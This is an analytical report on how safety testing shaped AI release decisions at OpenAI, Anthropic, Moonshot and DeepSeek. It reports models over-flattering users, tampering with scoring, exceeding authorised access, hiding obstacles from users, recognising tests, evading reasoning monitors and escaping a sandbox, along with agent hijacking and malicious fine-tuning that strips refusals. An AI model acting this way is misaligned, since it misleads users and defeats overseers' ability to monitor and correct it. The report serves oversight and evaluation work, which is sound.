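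Waiting for AISI's full report would have meant a delay of 52 days from the first warning instead of 27. The extra 25 days would have been a small delay for the first model at the highest danger level. Waiting would also have required OpenAI to explain the comparison with Sol before release. The framework did not require OpenAI to wait for outside testers to finish.

The finding did, however, lead OpenAI to interrupt Astra's development and add monitoring it had not used for customers before. These changes went further than those for Opus 4 or Mythos Preview, where the findings affected safeguards or access but did not visibly slow training.

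## Three OpenAI launches where testers raised concerns

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of poor results in safety tests. Testers also had concerns before two earlier launches, GPT-4o in May 2024 and an update to it in April 2025, but OpenAI went ahead with both.

Only the 2024 case was about tests for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 update flattered people, and GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. OpenAI's framework sets no capability threshold for either kind of behaviour. But each time, the company had to decide whether its testers' concerns justified changing a planned launch. Behaviour also affects how much harm a capability can do. A model that can break into well-defended systems is more dangerous if it ignores the limits its user sets.

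### GPT-4o: a week of tests before a fixed date

GPT-4o was an early test of the framework OpenAI had published in December 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that staff had to fit the safety tests into one week. Three people told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

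OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It also said it had initially held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the schedule had been tight and the company was rethinking its approach.

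These accounts are compatible, because a team can run every planned test in a week and still have no time to repeat a strange result, try harder to draw out an ability, or build a safeguard that the results show is needed. Hurried testing therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is.

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. It rated the model Medium overall because of its persuasive writing, and Low in the other areas. OpenAI's framework allowed the release of a Medium model, so the ratings give no sign that the company overrode a finding. The complaint was that the launch date left little chance for a finding to affect the release. The party invitations are weak evidence of this, since OpenAI could have cancelled the party. The delayed features suggest that OpenAI was more willing to postpone parts of the product than to postpone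 the launch.

### Shorter testing in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. For o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release, some testers had less than a week.

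OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, got access to o3 about three weeks before its release. METR said it had tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple supporting software, and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. It still found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% to 2% of its task attempts, for example by tampering with the scoring.

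A short test can find behaviour this common but will usually miss rarer problems. In 200 independent runs, testers have about an 87% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100 runs, but only a 2% chance if it happens once in 10,000. Automation helps by letting testers do many more runs in a day. It helps much less with thinking of new ways to use a model, which is probably why GPT-4's testers were still making discoveries after two months.

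### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic (inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear). It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post that is unusually frank about how the company weighed the evidence.

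The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

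OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back the update when the figures were favourable. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test could not have shown whether the experts were right, because people tend to enjoy sycophancy. They were likely to rate the update well whether it had made the model more helpful or just more flattering. The choice is still easy to understand, since the experts' objection was vague and the figures came from many more people.

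An average can also hide serious harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an update raises the share of answers users approve of from 70% to 73%, but in one conversation in 500 it encourages someone to stop taking necessary medication. Some of those users would probably approve, but even if they all disapproved, the average would fall only to about 72.9%, and the update would still look like an improvement.

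OpenAI reversed the decision quickly. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own computers and the old version was ready to use.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well and even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

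The experts' unease did not affect the April launch, but the failure made similar concerns more likely to influence later decisions. OpenAI's promise still did not make such findings binding. It did not specify how serious a concern had to be, or require anyone who overrode one to do so openly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help.

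Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had regressed in two areas and was not reliable enough to release. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes these as two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor.

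The two faults are worse together. If an agent uses an account without permission but reports it accurately, the user can change the password and undo the damage. If the agent leaves this out of its report, the user may never find out.

Jain also told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An agent needs persistence to be of much help, because it has to keep working after an error message. But if it never gives up, it may treat a refusal of access as another error to get around.

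OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had relied on this good behaviour to justify releasing GPT-6 Astra, and it could not simply reuse that argument for GPT-6.1 Astra if the newer model did not behave as well.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI decided. The Journal wrote that the company was "scrapping" the release, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) said it had cancelled its plans. The Associated Press called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had "chosen not to release" the model. The difference matters because scrapping a model sounds like a much greater sacrifice than delaying one.

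Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI gave up on releasing this version, but Jackson reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that the company planned to use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. It could therefore keep much of the expensive work and try to correct the behaviour with further training. It also kept the 6.1 name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes tests of whether that model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

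### How GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same matters

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra.

The new model's results were mixed. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that imitate agents' work, according to the system card's summary (discussed point by point in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI therefore seems to have reversed most or all of GPT-6.1 Astra's decline in staying within scope.

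GPT-6.2 Astra did less well on honest reporting. In two tests, it failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". A user who asks for an analysis of five files and gets a confident report based on four may make a bad decision without knowing anything went wrong. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions, but they don't necessarily help customers who use the model outside Codex.

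OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in part of that area. These decisions may be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra may have regressed much further, and it also had the problem with scope. Omitting an obstacle is also usually less serious than concealing an action. But without public scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed, or whether OpenAI accepted a lower one.

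The good results are also somewhat weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same scores were in September, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That may be too strong, since the model could have become better at recognising tests without behaving differently in them. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so the company arguably needed better evidence than before.

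OpenAI strengthened one safeguard before this launch after outside testers reported a weakness. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether the model would help people get around the screening meant to stop them obtaining dangerous biological material. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all their normal safeguards had refused throughout, so the change strengthened a second barrier and did not fix a weakness that the public could have exploited.

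SecureBio had time to report a problem and then test the correction. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. That is about as long as METR had with o3, but reporting a problem early enough to test the correction may matter more than the total number of days.

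### Why OpenAI held back one model and not the others

The table compares the three decisions.

| | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' concern | Too little time | The model felt slightly off | Worse at staying within scope and reporting its actions |
| Evidence for launching | A rating within the framework's limit | Good automated tests and user reactions | Better at writing and at long tasks |
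| Existing rule about the concern | No minimum time for tests | No behavioural test for sycophancy | A promise to block launches over bad behaviour |
| What OpenAI could offer instead | GPT-4 Turbo | The previous GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra |
| Decision | Launch on the date, with some features later | Launch, then withdraw within days | Withhold |

The launches differ most obviously in the evidence the testers had. In 2024 they objected to the process but had no alarming result, and in 2025 they had an impression that conflicted with the figures. In 2026 they had two tests on which the new model did worse than the one already on sale. Such a result is easy to act on because people only have to agree that deception should not increase, without deciding how much is acceptable in general.

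Comparing a new model only with the last one is a poor standard, though, because the new model can pass with the same faults. GPT-6 Astra had serious ones. The UK AI Security Institute published its report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks on the day OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra also shows that a measured regression does not always stop a launch.

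OpenAI's rules had also improved. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had named deception as a possible reason to block a launch, and GPT-6.1 Astra fits that description well. By September 2026, the company also required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them. These changes plausibly gave Jain's team a stronger position than the expert testers had in 2025. The evidence is mostly that the changes came first, because Jain spoke of "an extremely high bar" rather than a particular rule that the model had failed.

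Who had the authority to stop the launch may also have mattered, but this is hard to judge. In 2025 OpenAI wrote only that "we" had decided to go ahead. In 2026 its head of safety systems publicly defended the decision. This suggests that the safety staff had considerable influence over it, but doesn't show that they could have stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted.

Recent incidents probably made the finding much harder to dismiss. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company had since disclosed other cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. The finding that a new model was more likely to overstep therefore concerned a problem that had just occurred. The incidents also increased the loss OpenAI could expect from a bad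 release, as in the invented example with the larger loss.

Political attention is harder to assess. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House, where they were under pressure to show that they could control their models. Withholding a model was convenient to mention there. But the announcement also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a company would normally want to show a new model. Jackson points out that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. So publicity may help explain how OpenAI presented the decision, but it is a poor explanation for the decision itself.

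OpenAI also gave up less by waiting in 2026. It had an older model to offer in all three cases, but the one it had in 2026, GPT-6 Astra, was less than four weeks old, while GPT-4 Turbo was already six months old in May 2024. OpenAI also expected its next models to be more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer loses little by skipping a version when the next one is a few weeks away, particularly if the next one can use the same base model.

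The finding still seems to have changed OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had a product better at the work customers pay for and a reported plan to launch it in October, and it changed the plan after the tests. This sort of evidence was missing for Claude Mythos Preview. The main alternative explanation is that OpenAI would have skipped GPT-6.1 anyway because a better model was nearly ready. That is possible, but it would not explain why the company gave a reason that made its technology look unreliable.

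We can't tell from this case whether the same two regressions would have stopped a launch in a month with fewer incidents, or the launch of a model with no successor expected soon. The incidents, the better rules and the small downside to waiting were all present at once, and any of them may have been necessary.

### Whether the decision should be OpenAI's

Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right choice but found it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one making it. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and when its agents accessed Australian government medical data, it apparently took weeks to tell officials. Every developer also has a financial incentive to offer the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI stays careful, a competitor may use the delay to get ahead.

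In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem, which is a reason for outsiders to run different tests on the next version. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, also quoted there, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it peculiar that anyone was debating whether to withhold the model. He added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

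A reader replied to Jackson that OpenAI had created the model, so only OpenAI could decide not to release it. The reader is partly right, since a company doesn't need a regulator's permission to keep a product off the market. Oversight is needed when a company wants to release a model despite its testers' concerns. Jackson's objection is therefore more a reason to worry about launches like the earlier two than a criticism of what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

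Oversight would have helped more with the 2024 launch than with the April 2025 update. In 2024, an outside authority could have required more than a week of testing without having to judge the results. In April 2025, it would have seen the same good scores and satisfied users that OpenAI saw, along with a vague complaint from a few experts, and would very likely have approved the update. A test for sycophancy would have helped there, as would more willingness to trust people who had used the model and disliked something they could not yet measure.

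## Open-weight models: tests before and after an irreversible release

OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. Anyone can download the model, run it in private and train it further. The developer can't switch off the downloaded copies, see how people use them or add a filter.

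A dangerous-capability finding is much less useful if it comes after the developer has published the model's weights. In a hypothetical case, a model would be useful to attackers for 36 months, and testers discover a dangerous ability two months after release. A developer that hosts the model can block the ability and prevent the remaining 34 months of misuse, but one that has published the weights can prevent almost none of it. The finding may still help defenders prepare or affect the next model.

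Most of the safeguards in earlier cases also fail when somebody else runs a copy of the model. These include classifiers, account bans and restricted access of the kind Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview. Refusal training stays in the weights, but an attacker can remove it with more training. So a test of the model as released is a poor measure of the risk. Before publishing weights, a developer needs to know how dangerous other people could make the model.

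### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The company wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history", according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025).

Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

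They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory instructions that o3 had added errors to. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

The table compares the fine-tuned model with the experts' scores that OpenAI used as reference points.

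| Test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of making a biological weapon | 20% | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory instructions | 54% | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory instructions | 36.4% | Below |
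| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | None completed without hints |

The training helped considerably in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. It made little difference in hacking, where the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

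Overall, the fine-tuned model did no better than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. But o3 was already close to that threshold in biology, which makes the result less reassuring. SecureBio ran four more biological tests and found the two models about equal on average.

These results also describe only what OpenAI could achieve in the summer of 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their supporting software was simple. Better software can raise a model's score greatly, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. Once the weights are published, attackers can keep trying such improvements for years, including ones invented after OpenAI ran its tests.

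OpenAI had tried to reduce the danger earlier by filtering harmful material from the training data and roughly halving some of the biological data. The halving had no noticeable effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full data.

### A comparison that changed during the tests

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. At first it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher.

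Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing, and the company added them to the comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that these models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise risk. This was probably right, since OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rival models and so likely underestimated them. But a few weeks earlier, the same gpt-oss scores would have suggested that the release added more risk.

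If every developer reasons this way, the danger can grow through a series of small increases. For example, if each new open model scores 3 points above the best existing one, ten releases raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the absolute risk.

### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the fine-tuning method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked urgent. It added training on finding errors in laboratory instructions and built the test that uses unpublished instructions.

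METR (2025) says that OpenAI would consider reviewers' recommendations only if it could carry them out within 14 business days, and that METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account and asked it to remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

METR paid particular attention to the test on published laboratory instructions. Because o3 had beaten the experts on OpenAI's three other main biological tests, this one seemed important in deciding whether a model counted as High. Checks showed that an earlier version had overestimated the models' scores, and OpenAI corrected it. The new test partly addresses Ho and Berg's objection to tests based on published instructions, and o3 and gpt-oss fell short of the experts on it too.

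METR also asked OpenAI to state clearly what would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not show them to METR. Registering a threshold in advance stops a company from moving it after seeing the score, but outsiders can check that it wasn't moved only if they know the threshold.

### Would a bad result have stopped the release?

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss twice. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to something "unexpected and quite amazing". In July, with the launch planned for the following week, he said the company needed time for more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays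 release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, as saying "This one can't be deprecated."

The release came about three weeks later than planned. The July delay is good evidence that irreversibility made OpenAI more careful, but weaker evidence that a finding changed the decision, because OpenAI said it needed to run tests and did not mention a worrying result.

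A clear High rating would probably have stopped OpenAI from releasing this version of the model. The company's framework requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and few safeguards still work once the weights are public. OpenAI could instead have published a weaker model or tried to remove more of the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic had a much easier choice with Claude Opus 4, because it could add classifiers and still release the model.

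But a clear High rating was unlikely. The larger gpt-oss model had roughly the general ability of o4-mini, and OpenAI had already tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, so it had a fair idea of what the final tests would show. Choosing to release a model much less capable than its best probably limited the risk more than the final tests did.

The tests could have stopped the release if gpt-oss had proved much more dangerous than OpenAI expected, but it is unclear whether they would have if it had proved only slightly more dangerous. OpenAI kept its thresholds private and made the rating by weighing all the evidence, so it could have explained away a score slightly above the experts'. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to" the decision to release, which seems a fair description.

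### DeepSeek: findings about models already in circulation

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. People had been downloading DeepSeek's models since January.

CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It was more worried about the security of DeepSeek's models than about their capabilities. In simulated work, CAISI gave agents malicious instructions intended to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. Some of the diverted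 agents sent fraudulent emails or stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The hijacking result is more useful than the jailbreak result because a company that builds an agent wants it to ignore malicious instructions and will keep any protection against them. An attacker who has the weights can train refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The gap between 94% and 8% therefore matters for hosted services but is weak evidence of how safe it is to publish weights.

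No public evidence suggests that the evaluation changed a later DeepSeek release. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that by July 2026 Britain's AISI had named DeepSeek V4-Pro among the open models that had narrowed the gap with closed models in hacking.

### Kimi K3: a finding four days before the weights

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the hosted model and published their results on 23 July, before the irreversible step of releasing the weights.

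The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports results on two tests that the agencies had also used for American models. On the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking in June. K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average.

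That one success matters more for an open model than for a hosted one. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, the first model to complete this attack, whereas anyone would soon be able to download K3. The network had weak defences, which limits what can be concluded about either model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to its statement in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*. There is no public sign that the findings affected this decision. They showed K3 well behind the best closed models, which gave Moonshot a reason to go ahead, and four days would have left little time to retrain it. But The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

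### Moonshot removes hacking data from the next model

Moonshot did change its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it introduced the model in October, it said it had removed security-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

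Moonshot also measured the effect of removing the data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes a test in which the model received source code, a short hint and a program with a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control. A version trained with that data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81.0%. The older K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash 85.7%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

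Removing the data therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It did bring K3.1 Pro's score on this test below that of DeepSeek's model, which the version trained with the data would have beaten. Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But under this principle, companies may release models that are better at hacking whenever the closed models improve.

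This looks like instrumental use of Moonshot's own tests, which had shown hacking ability increasing as training continued. It is harder to say whether the AISI and CAISI findings contributed, because Moonshot had other reasons for caution. K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. China had also proposed export controls on AI hacking tools about a week before the announcement. The proposal is unlikely to be the main cause, since Moonshot must have trained the model without the data before then, although it may have known the rules were coming.

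Moonshot's comparison is more informative than most developers' risk assessments because it shows a safeguard's effect. But it covers only hacking, and Moonshot chose both the test and the standard.

AISI tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks and published the results on 8 December, about a month after the weights came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5's level. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners in June, but about five months later anyone could download a model with similar ability on these tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42.

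### Other uses of the findings

Findings about an open model can still be useful to people who had no part in releasing it. AISI estimated in July that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders can treat this gap as a warning period, since they have roughly that long after a closed model becomes capable of a new kind of attack before attackers can get the same capability from an open model, without the developer's restrictions. This is conceptual use, and it requires no action from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

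The clearest effect on another developer's decision was at OpenAI, which used its tests of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 to argue that gpt-oss added little risk. The effect on customers is less clear. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but that figure covers the months before its evaluation, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind afterwards.

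The US government used the DeepSeek findings to promote American products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests don't support such a general claim, because the only foreign models CAISI had tested came from one Chinese company. This was mostly symbolic use, since the government already wanted American AI to lead.

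Such aims plausibly affect the evaluations too. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and one of CAISI's tasks is to help advance American leadership in AI. Its DeepSeek report measured how easily attackers could hijack models and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Repeating those narratives may matter to a buyer, but it has little to do with severe harm.

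None of this makes the measurements wrong. In their K3 assessment, CAISI and a British agency reported that K3 was the strongest open model at hacking on their tests but was far behind American models. Open weights also make an evaluation easier to check, since researchers anywhere can run the same public benchmarks on the same model. They can't do this with CAISI's private benchmarks, so a sceptic has good reason to rely more on the public ones.

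## Anthropic's risk report, METR's review and a delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Most of the decisions in the earlier cases were about existing models, but this one was about when to start training a more capable one. Three months before the announcement, Anthropic had published a long assessment of the risk from its current models. METR, the nonprofit that had tested o3, reviewed the assessment in October, shortly before training was due to begin.

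### How Anthropic concluded that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had in mid-July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model it calls Model 2. The report assesses the risks from misaligned models, AI that automates AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low.

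Anthropic first argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then considered several kinds of misalignment, asking how likely or harmful each was and whether its controls would prevent a catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of it | Would controls prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
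| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Low risk | No separate rating |

Anthropic was least sure that its controls would stop a pervasively misaligned model, so it needed good evidence that it didn't have one. It drew on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to go wrong, on how it trained the current models, and on its alignment tests. Anthropic judged severe misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind of evidence alone, but "very unlikely" based on all of it together.

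This is legitimate if the four kinds of evidence would fail for different reasons, but they may share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. If a model behaves well only in tests, both the current assessment and the earlier ones could be misleading. Anthropic also acknowledged that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, which matters for a company about to train a larger model.

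The report also describes some of Anthropic's own lapses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including one instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources went unmonitored, and training that put pressure on how models wrote out their reasoning. Such pressure is a problem because monitors read the reasoning for signs of bad intent, and a model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless.

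### Why METR agreed, and why that was not very reassuring

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment argument. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR says none of the review's conclusions changed before publication.

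METR's best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the evidence about alignment and monitoring is weak, the case for low risk has to rest mostly on the models' limited capabilities.

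An incident that summer supports the same conclusion. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Mythos 5 went beyond what the institute had authorised in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its hacking safeguards, so customers would not have faced the same risk, but the incident still showed that the model would go beyond what it was allowed to do.

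Anthropic also took a long time to find some incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of hacking tests, which found three cases of Claude models breaking into outside systems. This search missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The second search is reassuring, but the company had taken about seven months to notice that a model had broken into a real system.

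A safety argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a 1% chance that such a model would get past Anthropic's controls and cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.05%. If the next model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 30% chance of getting past the controls and causing a catastrophe, the risk is 1.5%, or thirty times as high. Better alignment or stronger controls could make the next model safer, unlike the limited capabilities of the July models. METR could therefore agree that the risk was low and still be seriously worried about the training run planned for November.

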